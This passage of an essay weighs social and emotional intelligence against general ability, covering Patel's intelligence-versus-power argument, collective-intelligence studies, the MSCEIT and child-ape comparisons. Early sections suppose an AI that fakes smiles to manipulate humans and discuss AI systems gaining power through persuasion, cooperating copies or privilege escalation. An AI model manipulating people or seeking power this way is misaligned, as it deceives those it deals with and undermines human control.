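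The critique may also apply less to machines than to humans. Yudkowsky says that empathy is a human way of predicting other minds and that other ways are possible. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has to deal with humans to get them. It could model people directly, as complicated machines with levers, and display a smile whenever that was useful, without feeling anything for them. Such an AI would use the same methods on people as on everything else, so its social skill would be a better sign of general ability than ours is.

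It is less clear whether real AI systems would lack all sympathy. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* describes how an agent could acquire a little sympathy by accident. The agent learns to estimate how rewarding each situation is for itself. If its internal representation of another agent is close to its representation of itself, these estimates may also assign some reward to good things that happen to the other agent, even if its reward function is purely selfish. The effect should be weaker for agents that it represents as very different from itself.

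### A politician among aliens

A thought experiment can help separate skill with humans from skill with minds in general. A gifted politician, who remembers every name and can sense when an audience is turning against him, finds himself among aliens whose emotions are unfamiliar. They go still when they are delighted, feel ashamed when they receive a gift, and have a strong feeling, with no human equivalent, when two strangers agree. The politician has a perfect translator but no money, office or reputation, and he must persuade the aliens to share their water with a neighbouring town.

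We would learn very little from his first week, because he would probably offend someone by offering a gift, as would anybody else who didn't know the rules. We would learn more by seeing how quickly he improves compared with someone who learns well in general but is bad with people. The engineer could be that person, if we assume she has poor social skills.

| The politician at first | After a year | Likely explanation |
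|---|---|---|
| Fails | No better than the engineer | His gift depended on minds like his own |
| Fails | Far ahead of the engineer | He learns quickly about other agents, whatever they feel |
| Succeeds | Far ahead of the engineer | He has a broad skill, or the aliens are less strange than they look |

Even in the second case, we wouldn't know whether the politician was quick to learn about agents or quick to learn about everything. To find out, we could also give him and the engineer an unfamiliar alien machine to repair. If the politician does better with the aliens and the engineer does better with the machine, the politician's ability is wider than skill with humans but narrower than general intelligence. That is roughly what Thorndike meant by social intelligence.

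Early success would also be hard to interpret because the politician could get his water by offering a fair trade, without understanding the aliens' emotions. Yudkowsky thinks a significant fraction of evolved alien species might have sympathy, and that even unsympathetic aliens might make treaties and keep them for fear of reprisal. A proper test would need to include aliens who gain nothing material from agreeing.

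A defender of charisma can object, with some justification, that the test is unfair because the engineer's skills would look just as narrow in a world with different physics. But the laws of physics are the same on the aliens' planet as on ours, so her calculations would still work there, while the politician's ability to read people might not. She can also measure an unfamiliar material before she builds with it. To match this, the politician would need an equally explicit way to investigate an unfamiliar mind.

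How much the politician's failure to charm an alien should count depends on which environments matter. On Legg and Hutter's measure, a skill that works on only one species adds very little to the score. Chollet's standard considers tasks relevant to humans, so the failure hardly matters there.

### The dispute about Stalin

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

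Patel considered an alternative definition of intelligence as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. But the most powerful people aren't the best at this, and he suggests that this skill might correlate even less with extreme power than height does.

Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this, because their designers isolated a kind of strategic reasoning and rewarded it.

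Patel does not deny that AI could be dangerous or very capable. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. In May he claimed that training AI systems to be very good at economically valuable tasks such as coding isn't strongly correlated with making them powerful. He expected automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

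Patel's example of Stalin is an objection to measuring intelligence by results alone. It is a much weaker objection to Legg and Hutter, because Stalin's control of the Soviet state was part of his environment. As with Hanson's objection about wealth, a fair comparison would give other people the same office and also test Stalin in other environments, such as a workshop with a broken steam engine. Stalin would still deserve some credit, because he was born a cobbler's son and had to gain the office.

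That last point is also a problem for Patel's explanation. People often acquire authority and trust by using social skill, so these are not simply alternatives to it. A president has authority because he won an election, and he may have won it partly because voters liked him. Patel is right that once someone holds an office, most of their power comes from the office. But he leaves open how much of that authority came from charisma, luck, money or family.

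Several readers argued that intelligence can matter a lot without being the main difference between powerful people and everyone else. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points. Another replied that the extra points would hurt him, because pausing to think looks weak on television. Nobody can test this, but either answer is compatible with intelligence being one input among several.

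A related reply is that humans are fairly similar in ability, so other things decide who gets ahead. Suppose that power is the sum of ability and everything else, that the two are unrelated, and that among people everything else has three times the standard deviation of ability. The correlation between ability and power is then about 0.32, and plenty of powerful people will have unremarkable minds. If including machines makes the standard deviation of ability nine times as large, the correlation rises to about 0.95, although ability has the same effect on power as before.

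This calculation answers Patel's inference from presidents and physicists, but it assumes that machines get the same share of everything else as people do. At present an AI can't stand for election or inherit a kingdom, so it might start far behind.

A long reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that machines could get around this by working together in large numbers. People have to pool their different abilities to pursue complex goals, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Patel can't easily dismiss this argument, because he also stresses that groups achieve more than individuals. But the copies would still need outsiders to trust them, unless they could achieve their goals without outsiders.

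Readers disagreed about how hard that trust would be to win. One imagined an election in which only one candidate, an AI, could talk to every voter individually. Another answered that such a candidate would still have to prove who had authorised its actions. A third expected people to hand more control to AI models as the models became more emotionally intelligent. If that happens, charisma will be one way an AI turns ability into power. Experiments are needed to determine how persuasive current systems are.

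### Intelligence as a way of gaining access

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* links intelligence to power without equating them. In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining access rights that nobody meant to give you. The essay distinguishes the power people have in themselves from "keyholder" power, which they have because the world contains locks that open for them. A billionaire can move money because the bank recognises his password and signature. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Aragorn has many skills, but he becomes king mainly because he is the rightful heir.

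On this account, intelligence is the ability to gain access you didn't start with, particularly by routes that nobody intended. A hacker does this by exploiting a flaw in a program, and a confidence man by exploiting a bank clerk's weaknesses. Much of charisma would count as intelligence because it gets people to grant access. Stalin's rise to power would be evidence of his intelligence, but his orders as ruler would mostly be evidence of his position.

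The essay warns against treating intelligence simply as the rate at which someone's power grows, because having power makes it easier to get more. Suppose an heir starts with 100 units of wealth that grow by 5% a year, and a cleverer newcomer starts with 1 unit that grows by 10%. After 50 years the heir has about 1,147 units and the newcomer about 117, and the newcomer needs almost a century to catch up. Judging them by their wealth, or by how much they gained in a typical year, would wrongly rank the heir as more intelligent for most of their lives.

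*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* also suggests two reasons why politicians might not seem clever. One is that people don't normally think of the mental side of charisma as intelligence, so politicians could be smarter than they look. The other is that voters may not want a brilliant schemer in charge, because it is easier to check that a plain person with simple principles will serve their interests. If so, looking clever could lose a politician votes, and the weak correlation that Patel describes would partly reflect what voters choose.

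The essay leaves open what this means for superintelligent AI. According to the essay, a sufficiently intelligent machine could probably make a sudden leap in power, for example by inventing nanotechnology. But probably no individual has made such a drastic leap since humans began to allocate resources by privilege, and escalation may get harder as people put more of the world behind locks. World leaders, who know how much their own power depends on position, may underestimate what a superintelligence could do, while the essay's readers, who tend to be outsiders and self-taught, may overestimate it.

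### Clever people and clever groups

Patel supports his view of power by citing the economist Garett Jones's finding that an individual's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. In *Hive Mind*, Jones also describes the link between a nation's average test scores and its income per person as strong. The correlation can't show how much higher scores contribute to wealth, since wealth can also raise scores through better schools and healthier children.

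Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether some groups do better than others at everything, as Spearman had asked about schoolchildren. Across two studies, 699 people worked in groups on tasks of varying complexity, including puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. The first study had 40 groups of three, which worked for up to five hours, and the second had 152 groups of two to five.

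Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' performance, within the 30% to 50% typical for tests of individuals. Woolley and colleagues called it the c factor, for collective intelligence.

A group's c factor was correlated with how evenly its members took turns to speak, the proportion of women in the group, and the members' average social sensitivity. The researchers measured social sensitivity with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and judge what each person pictured is thinking or feeling. The c factor was not strongly correlated with the members' average intelligence or with that of the most intelligent member.

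If this is right, social skill is useful not only for charming people but also for solving puzzles as a group. The 2014 paper found that scores on the eyes test predicted collective intelligence equally well when the groups worked online, so the test seems to measure something broader than reading the faces of people in the room. *The Insensitive Ruins It All* (Meslec, Aggarwal and Curseu, 2016) found that a group depends more on its least sensitive member than on its most sensitive one, and that the others could not make up for the least sensitive person.

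None of this evidence quite supports Patel's argument that intelligent people benefit the group even when they don't benefit themselves. Woolley and colleagues found that members' intelligence did little for a small group. Patel could still be right, because a nation has decades to make use of an invention, while a laboratory group has only an afternoon. But the experiment is better evidence that social skill matters than that clever populations do.

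Other researchers have disputed almost every part of it. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the data in 2017 and concluded that they gave little support to a general factor of group performance. *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment* mentions a meta-analysis that also cast doubt on the c factor. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study, describes the structure of group intelligence as still under debate, and avoids the issue by also reporting each group's raw total on 49 test items.

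Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported a contrary result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in intelligence between groups. They found no support for the claims about women and turn-taking.

The largest analysis supports the original finding. In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported a robust collective intelligence factor. They found that how well a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' individual skill did. Members' social perceptiveness explained why groups with more women did better.

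Riedl's analysis deserves more weight than Bates and Gupta's because it has much more data, but Woolley and Malone, two of the original researchers, co-wrote it. An equally large analysis by people with no stake in the c factor would be more convincing. For now, social sensitivity seems likely to help groups somewhat, and it is quite uncertain whether individual intelligence helps them a little or a lot.

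The two explanations also overlap. Bates and Gupta found that people with higher IQs tended to do better on the eyes test, so a group with sensitive members will often have intelligent members too. To separate the explanations, researchers need to know how distinct skill at reading emotions is from general ability.

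## Tests of emotional intelligence and their relation to general ability

The best-known test of emotional intelligence as an ability is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which came out in 2002. It has 141 items, with two tasks for each of the four branches of the model it is based on. For perceiving emotions, people rate how much happiness, fear or anger a face or picture expresses. For using emotions, they judge which moods would help with a particular kind of work, and match feelings to physical sensations. For understanding emotions, they identify which feelings combine to form others and how one feeling turns into another. For managing emotions, they rate how well various actions would preserve or change somebody's mood.

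A typical item on understanding emotions might describe a man who is already anxious about his workload when his supervisor gives him another project. The test-taker chooses the feeling the man most probably has from a list that includes "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "jittery". Most people would choose "overwhelmed", and they are presumably right. But nobody can prove it like the answer to a sum, so the test needs another way of deciding which answers are correct.

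### Scoring by the crowd and by experts

Consensus scoring scores each answer by the share of a large sample that chose it. If 70% of people choose "overwhelmed" and 10% choose "jittery", those answers earn 0.7 and 0.1. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), which introduces a revised version of the test, explains the original reasoning that, because emotional expressions and language evolved, the general view of what a smile means should be a good guide to its actual meaning.

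Expert scoring is calculated the same way, but from the answers of a panel of emotion researchers instead of the public. An answer chosen by 81% of the experts scores 0.81. The MSCEIT's developers recommended expert scoring after critics complained that the general consensus might not identify people who were unusually good at understanding emotions.

Suppose a test has ten items, and 80% of people answer eight of them correctly. Each of the other two shows a guest who thanks his host warmly but is secretly furious. Only 20% of people notice the anger, and 60% think he is grateful.

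| | Sees what most people see | Also notices the anger |
|---|---|---|
| Eight easy items | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Two hard items | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **Consensus score** | **7.6** | **6.8** |
| **Correct answers** | **8** | **10** |

Consensus scoring counts the most popular answer to a test question as the correct one. Austin and Saklofske (2005), in *Far Too Many Intelligences?*, argue that this is a problem for subtle social situations, which presumably take above-average ability to understand, so the most popular answer is likely to be wrong. When it is, a person who reads emotions perfectly scores lower than someone who gives the popular answer. Consensus scoring should work tolerably well for obvious expressions such as scowls, but it works badly for the cases that would distinguish an exceptional negotiator from an ordinary one.

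Expert scoring improves on consensus scoring only if the experts judge emotions better than the public does. Austin and Saklofske doubt that emotion researchers necessarily do. Someone can know the research on anger and still fail to notice that another person is angry. Austin and Saklofske also report that, on an earlier test by the same test developers, consensus and expert scores had relatively low correlations, and the differences between groups changed with the scoring method.

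Researchers have tried several other ways of deciding which answers are correct. One is to ask the person in the photograph or story what they felt, but this works only for some questions, and that person's reaction may have been unusual. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts based the answers to a test of emotional understanding on a single theory of how people's appraisals of events produce emotions. This gives each question a definite answer, but if the theory is wrong about a case, a test-taker who understands it correctly will lose marks.

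The MSCEIT 2 uses a method called veridical scoring. Eight psychologists who had published research on emotion received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the relevant findings for each branch. They marked every possible answer to 159 items as deserving full, partial or no credit, then discussed their disagreements. They discarded items that had no clear answer. Under this system, someone can earn full marks for an answer that most of the public would reject, which in principle removes the main objection.

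Removing the items that experts can't agree on probably also removes some of the hardest questions about people. The revised test still measures high scorers less precisely than low scorers, although its designers tried to even this out. Scores average 100, as on IQ tests. The 95% range for true ability is about 76 to 94 for someone who scores 85, and about 115 to 145 for someone who scores 130. The test can therefore show that a person is above average, but not whether she is good or extraordinary. Its designers suggest that tests of reasoning about people may generally have this weakness.

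Another problem with the original test was that three of its four branches used rating scales, and some people habitually pick higher numbers than others. Two people might see the same faint sadness in a face and rate it 2 and 4. If each person keeps their habit throughout the test, scores on the three branches will correlate partly because of these habits. The MSCEIT 2 mostly uses multiple choice and ranking instead.

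These changes make a large difference. When 221 people took both versions about two weeks apart, their overall scores correlated at .69, after corrections for unreliable measurement and the sample's narrow range of ability. The two overall scores therefore share less than half their variation. The correlation was .93 for understanding emotions but only .29 for using emotions, which the new test calls connecting emotions. Findings from one version may not carry over to the other. Because the questions changed along with the scoring, these results don't show that the old scoring was at fault. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso earn royalties from both tests, and the test's publisher paid for the 2025 studies, so an independent comparison would be useful.

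### Locke's objection to the concept

In *Why emotional intelligence is an invalid concept* (2005), Edwin Locke, a psychologist known for his work on motivation, argued that emotional intelligence is not a form of intelligence and that it is defined so broadly that the term has no intelligible meaning. Better test scoring would not answer these objections.

Locke took intelligence to be the ability to grasp abstractions. On this view, someone who reasons well about jealousy is using the same intelligence she might apply to tax law. He also argued that noticing one's own feelings takes no special kind of intelligence, since it is mostly a matter of choosing to look inward. He concluded that introspection, empathy, planning and creative thinking have nothing in common that would justify putting them under one name.

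Other psychologists had said much the same about social intelligence. Austin and Saklofske quote Joseph Matarazzo, who wrote in 1972 that it was "just general intelligence applied to social situations".

The complaint about breadth applies strongly to Goleman's popular version, which included zeal and good character, but less to the four-branch model, which confines itself to reasoning about emotions. Ashkanasy and Daus (2005), in *Rumors of the Death of Emotional Intelligence in Organizational Behavior*, defended the research against Locke and two other critics. They argued that it grew out of recent scientific advances in the study of emotion, not out of a utopian political agenda, as two of the three critics had claimed. They may well be right about the motives, but Locke's conceptual argument doesn't depend on them.

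Mayer and Locke disagree less about what intelligence is than they seem to. In Emotion Researcher's *Q & A On Emotional Intelligence With John (Jack) D. Mayer*, Mayer says that he too regards intelligence as the capacity for abstract reasoning, such as understanding meanings and knowing when a generalisation might fail. He thinks people can reason this way about emotions, and Locke is unlikely to deny it. They disagree about whether reasoning well about emotions is a separate ability.

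Locke's argument that emotional intelligence is just intelligence applied to emotions isn't enough to settle whether it is a separate ability. Verbal ability could also be called "intelligence applied to words", but psychologists measure it separately because some people are much better with words than with shapes. If people who reason well about shapes and sums always reasoned equally well about feelings, Locke would be right that the new term adds nothing, but we need test scores to find out whether they do.

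### Questionnaires and personality

Questionnaires on emotional intelligence ask people to describe themselves, which avoids the problem of deciding which answers are correct. A typical statement is "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others". John Antonakis, who studies leadership, points out in *Emotional Intelligence: The Hype, the Hope, the Evidence* (2015) that it is too easy to agree with such a statement.

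The 3,000 people in the main MSCEIT 2 sample also rated their own emotional skills. Their ratings correlated with their test scores at −.07, which means that people who rated themselves highly did no better on the test than anyone else. The self-ratings and the test don't measure the same thing, though this may be because the test misses things that people know about themselves. *Emotional Intelligence: Some Research Findings and Remaining Questions* calls confusing the two a "jingle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name.

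The questionnaires seem to measure something a lot like personality. Austin and Saklofske combined several of their own studies, with 1,422 people in total, and compared questionnaire scores with the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality.

| Personality trait | Correlation with questionnaire score |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .44 |
| Agreeableness | .41 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 |
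| Openness | .25 |
| Neuroticism | −.29 |

None of these correlations alone is high enough to make the questionnaire redundant, but combined with a few other measures, they predict scores well. In 2015, a meta-analysis by Dana Joseph and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies of "mixed" questionnaires, which combine emotional skills with motivation and personality. The researchers predicted people's scores from three personality traits, general mental ability, emotional intelligence measured as an ability, confidence in one's own competence and ratings of one's own performance. The combined correlation was .79, so these measures accounted for about 62% of the variation in scores.

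Austin and Saklofske report small or zero correlations between personality and ability tests of emotional intelligence. The criticism that emotional intelligence is only relabelled personality therefore applies to much of the questionnaire research, but not to ability tests like the MSCEIT.

### How well the scores predict success

In an earlier meta-analysis, Joseph and Daniel Newman (2010) found that ability tests correlated with job performance at .18 and mixed questionnaires at .47. Both figures are statistically corrected for imperfect measurement. The second was remarkably high, and it seemed odd that self-descriptions predicted performance so much better than ability tests did. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled more studies in 2011 and found correlations between .24 and .30 for every type of measure. In the 2015 meta-analysis, mixed questionnaires correlated with supervisors' ratings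 at .29.

In 2020, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues did a similar analysis of academic performance, with more than 42,000 students. Here the ability tests predicted performance better than the questionnaires did.

| Year of meta-analysis | Outcome | Ability tests | Mixed questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Job performance | .18 | .47 |
| 2015 | Supervisors' ratings | – | .29 |
| 2020 | Academic performance | .24 | .19 |

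A correlation of .18 means that the scores account for about 3% of the variation in job performance. That is far below Goleman's figure of nearly 90%, even allowing for his broader definition.

The scores add even less for an employer who already knows applicants' general ability and personality. Suppose that general ability correlates at .40 with job performance and at .30 with scores on an emotional intelligence test. People who score higher on the test will tend to perform better because they tend to have more general ability, and this alone would produce a correlation of .30 × .40 = .12 between test scores and performance. If the actual correlation is .18, general ability already explains most of it. Adding the test would raise the share of the variation in performance that the employer can predict from 16% to only about 16.4%.

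Real data show the same kind of shrinkage. In the 2015 meta-analysis, the link between mixed questionnaires and job performance fell from .29 to −.02 once Joseph and colleagues controlled for the familiar measures. Antonakis had made a similar argument about leadership in *On why "emotional intelligence" will not predict leadership effectiveness beyond IQ* (2004), and his scepticism has held up well for questionnaires and job performance in general.

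Ability tests of emotional intelligence keep slightly more of their predictive value after controls for intelligence and personality. In the 2020 meta-analysis, they explained an extra 1.7% of the differences in academic performance. Tests of understanding emotions added 3.9% and tests of managing them added 3.6%, which suggests that a total score hides the most predictive parts. These gains are real but too modest for most universities to change their admissions.

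Bryan and Mayer (2021) note in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* that a new test can improve predictions without measuring anything new. Two short IQ tests together predict a student's grades better than one, because more measurement means less error. So a small gain from adding a test of emotional intelligence doesn't prove that it is a separate ability. Figures like these may also understate how useful emotional intelligence is, because an imprecise test makes any ability look less useful, and the MSCEIT is imprecise about the most able people.

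The link between emotional skill and job performance also varies widely between jobs, which an average across all jobs obscures. Joseph and Newman found that high scorers on ability tests of emotional intelligence did better in jobs with a lot of emotional labour, where workers have to display particular feelings to customers or patients, but slightly worse in jobs with little of it. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the value of emotional skill therefore depends on how heavily we weight environments that contain other people. A union should probably care how well its negotiator reads emotions, even if the average employer gains almost nothing by testing for this skill.

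### The case for a broad ability beneath g

The strongest evidence for treating emotional intelligence as an intelligence comes from MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*. They gave the MSCEIT and a range of conventional ability tests to 688 college students and compared several models of how the scores fit together:

- In a one-factor model, a single general ability explains every correlation, and emotional tests are just more tests of it.
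- In an oblique model, there are several abilities that correlate with one another, with nothing above them.
- In a hierarchical model, g affects the broad abilities, and each broad ability affects its own tests.
- In a bifactor model, g affects every test directly, and each group of tests also shares something that is independent of g.

MacCann and colleagues concluded that emotional intelligence belongs on the second level of the CHC model, alongside fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and visual processing.

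Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, repeated the analysis with 830 people and different tests, and also found that a hierarchical model described emotional intelligence best. FORRT's *Emotional intelligence is a second-stratum factor of intelligence*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only attempt to replicate the 2014 study, and as a successful one. Given the MSCEIT's problems, the use of different tests is reassuring because it makes it less likely that the result came from one peculiar way of scoring.

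Whether this supports the concept of emotional intelligence depends heavily on its loading on g, the general factor of intelligence. The square of that loading is the share of the variation in emotional intelligence scores that g explains.

| Loading of emotional intelligence on g | Explained by g | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 9% | 91% |
| .60 | 36% | 64% |
| .80 | 64% | 36% |
| .95 | 90% | 10% |

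Emotional intelligence can be both a proper intelligence and a separate one only if its loading on general ability is somewhere in the middle. If the loading were .30, emotional skill would clearly differ from general ability, but psychologists would have little reason to call it an intelligence, since mental abilities normally correlate well with one another. If it were .95, emotional skill would clearly be an intelligence, but a separate test would be almost pointless because an IQ test would give nearly the same information. A high loading therefore helps to answer Scarr, who doubted that social skill was an intelligence, but it also supports Locke, who thought it was ordinary intelligence under another name.

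*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* reports a correlation of around .60 between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities, estimated with a factor model that removes measurement error. If two abilities correlate only through general ability (g) and load on it equally, each loading would be about .77, and g would explain 60% of the variance in emotional intelligence.

Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis points to a lower figure. They collected 2,322 correlations from 87 studies with 24,627 people, and sorted the tests into three groups. People-centred tests measured emotional, social or personal intelligence, the last of which is reasoning about personality. Thing-centred tests covered shapes, numbers and abstract patterns. Mixed tests covered vocabulary, reading and long-term memory, which people use for both. These are the average correlations, corrected for unreliable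 measurement:

| | People-centred | Mixed | Thing-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred | .43 | | |
| Mixed | .36 | .62 | |
| Thing-centred | .29 | .43 | .74 |

Tests of the same kind correlate better with each other than with tests of other kinds, as we would expect if skill with people were partly distinct. We can estimate each kind's loading on g with Spearman's rule that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of .49 for people-centred tests, .73 for mixed tests and .59 for thing-centred tests reproduce all three correlations between the different kinds. On this estimate, g explains only about 24% of the variance in people-centred ability.

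The same loadings predict a correlation of .49 × .49 = .24 between two people-centred tests. The actual average is .43, so the tests must share something besides g. This calculation is rough because the averages come from different studies and samples. The good fit is also no evidence that the model is true, since one can almost always find three loadings to fit three correlations.

The gap between 24% and 60% is hard to explain fully. Part of it probably comes from the method. A factor model with several tests of each ability removes the quirks of individual tasks as well as random error, whereas Bryan and Mayer mostly compared individual tests and corrected only for unreliability. The older social tests don't explain the lower figure, since emotional intelligence correlated just as weakly with the various thing-centred abilities, from .17 to .29. Even the higher figure leaves 40% of the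 variation unexplained by g. Emotional intelligence therefore seems to be a mental ability that an IQ score measures poorly, but how poorly is still uncertain.

### One emotional ability or several

It is less clear that emotional intelligence is a single ability. The MSCEIT 2's designers predicted that a single factor would describe its items adequately, but it did not in the sample of 3,000 people, so they rejected the hypothesis. A model with one factor for each branch scored .934 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, just above the .92 they had set as their standard.

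Some of the four factors were more distinct than others. Understanding and managing emotions correlated at .91, so people who were good at one were nearly always good at the other. Perceiving emotions correlated with the other three at only .52 to .57, which is no higher than the usual correlation between two different broad abilities. The designers accept that perception might be a separate broad ability, but they want evidence from other tests before concluding that it is. Bryan and Mayer found a similar division. Tests of recognising emotions correlated with one another at .57, and general tests of emotional intelligence at .52, but the two types correlated with each other at only .33.

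Seeing that the factory owner is frightened and knowing what a frightened man will do next may be different abilities. Adding emotional skill to a general score as a single number could therefore hide a serious weakness in one of them.

Social intelligence is even harder to classify. Its correlation with emotional intelligence was only .23, no higher than its correlation with thing-centred abilities. In Bryan and Mayer's exploratory factor analysis of the average correlations, it grouped with reading and writing rather than with the abilities to which it is supposedly related. That grouping deserves little weight, since the correlation of .78 between social intelligence and reading and writing came from a single result.

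### Theory of mind and g

Theory of mind tests are another way to check how far understanding people depends on general ability. The most popular one for adults is the eyes test that Woolley and colleagues used in their research on groups. In 2014, Crystal Baker and colleagues combined studies of 3,583 people and found that eyes test scores correlated with intelligence at .24. The correlation was about the same for verbal and non-verbal intelligence.

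Thomas Coyle and colleagues (2018) estimated g from the ACT, an American college admissions exam, and compared it with several theory of mind tests. They report in *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind* that g predicted only limited variance among these tests.

A correlation of .24 means that intelligence accounts for only about 6% of the differences in scores on the eyes test, which could be taken as good evidence that understanding minds is largely separate from general ability. But a correlation can also be weak because the tests are unreliable. If the eyes test had a reliability of .50 and the IQ test .80, an observed correlation of .24 would correspond to a true one of about .38. Intelligence would then account for about 14% of the differences, which is still small.

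A more serious difficulty is that different theory of mind tests often correlate only weakly with each other. In 2019, Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay found minimal coherence among a variety of these tests in both children and adults. If the tests share little, their low correlations with g could mean that each measures a different narrow skill, such as matching words to photographs of eyes, rather than a broad social ability.

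### Older social tests and Gardner's personal intelligences

The first widely used test of social intelligence, the George Washington test of 1926, failed to separate social from verbal ability. Its questions covered areas such as judgement in social situations and memory for names and faces, but Robert L. Thorndike analysed it in 1936 and found that it mostly measured the ability to understand and work with words. According to Bryan and Mayer, failures like this discouraged research for decades.

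Clinicians sometimes treated the Picture Arrangement subtest of the Wechsler IQ tests as a measure of social judgement. In this subtest, people put pictures in the right order to tell a story, which usually involves working out what the characters are trying to do. Austin and Saklofske report little evidence that it measures social judgement.

These failures are weaker evidence against social intelligence than they may seem. Someone who reads slowly will do badly on a written test of tact, however tactful she is, so scores will correlate with verbal ability even if tact itself does not. But anyone who defends social intelligence this way has to accept that the old tests provide no evidence for it as a separate ability either.

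The psychologist Howard Gardner separated emotional and social skill from general ability much more sharply. His theory of multiple intelligences includes two personal intelligences: interpersonal intelligence, for understanding and interacting with others, and intrapersonal intelligence, for understanding oneself accurately enough to plan one's life. Gardner regarded his intelligences as relatively independent, rather than as parts of a hierarchy with g at the top. His theory became very popular in schools.

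In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults tests of Gardner's eight intelligences. The interpersonal tests loaded substantially on g, as did the tests of language, logic and spatial ability. The intrapersonal tests had lower loadings. If these were fair tests, skill at understanding other people is not independent of other abilities in the way Gardner's theory requires, and it looks more like the kind of broad ability MacCann and colleagues describe.

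Gardner replied that tests like these rely too much on language and logic, so the general factor comes from the test format rather than the abilities being tested. The objection is reasonable, and written tests of tact are suspect for the same reason, but he still needs a better measure. Austin and Saklofske report that his followers instead use portfolios, observation, work samples and self-descriptions. They say these methods are popular in education but don't meet the standards for sound measurement. A teacher who already thinks a pupil is clever may well rate her as good with people too, which would make the ratings correlate even if the abilities didn't.

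## An experiment comparing the social and physical skills of children and apes

People who define intelligence by success at goals usually start from the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is much bigger than the differences between people that test scores describe. GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, a wiki entry for readers interested in AI, gives a typical version of their argument. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans have learned to do an enormous variety of things that evolution never prepared them for, such as landing probes on Mars and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Some set of factors in the human brain therefore seems to produce a general capacity for learning.

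On this account, tasks that look unrelated have a lot in common. Sailing a ship, forging an anvil and fighting with a spear all involve correcting a movement while making it, though they would have seemed like separate talents to an ancient Greek. A brain that got better at making these corrections would get better at all three tasks.

It is less clear whether dealing with people has as much in common with other tasks. The wiki entry lists "outwitting other humans" with running and throwing stones as a specialised evolved ability, and suggests that a mind could be general without it. A rival view is that humans first had a specialised skill with people, then became good at everything else largely by using it to learn from one another.

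### What each view predicts

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the rival view, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for communicating, learning from others and working out what others think. On this view, children use these skills to absorb their group's tools, language and mathematics, so an early social advantage grows into an advantage at nearly everything. A child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

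The alternative is that larger brains gave humans better memory, faster learning and sounder inferences for every purpose.

| | If a general capacity came first | If social skills came first |
|---|---|---|
| Physical skills at two and a half | Children ahead of apes | Children level with apes |
| Social skills at two and a half | Children ahead by about as much | Children far ahead |
| Both kinds of skill in adults | Humans ahead | Humans ahead |

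On either view, human adults should do better than apes at both social and physical tasks, so Herrmann and colleagues tested children who were years too young for school.

### The test and the scores

The participants were 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children aged two and a half from a medium-sized German city. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Each participant took all 16 tasks in the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which lasted three to five hours spread over several days. In most tasks, a human experimenter sat behind a table, and the ape or child chose between hiding places, sometimes by putting a finger through a hole in a window.

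Ten tasks were about the physical world. Participants had to remember where a reward was, track it as it moved, pick the larger of two quantities, tell from a noise where food was hidden, or use a stick to reach something. The other six tasks were social and included copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying to do after watching them fail.

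| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
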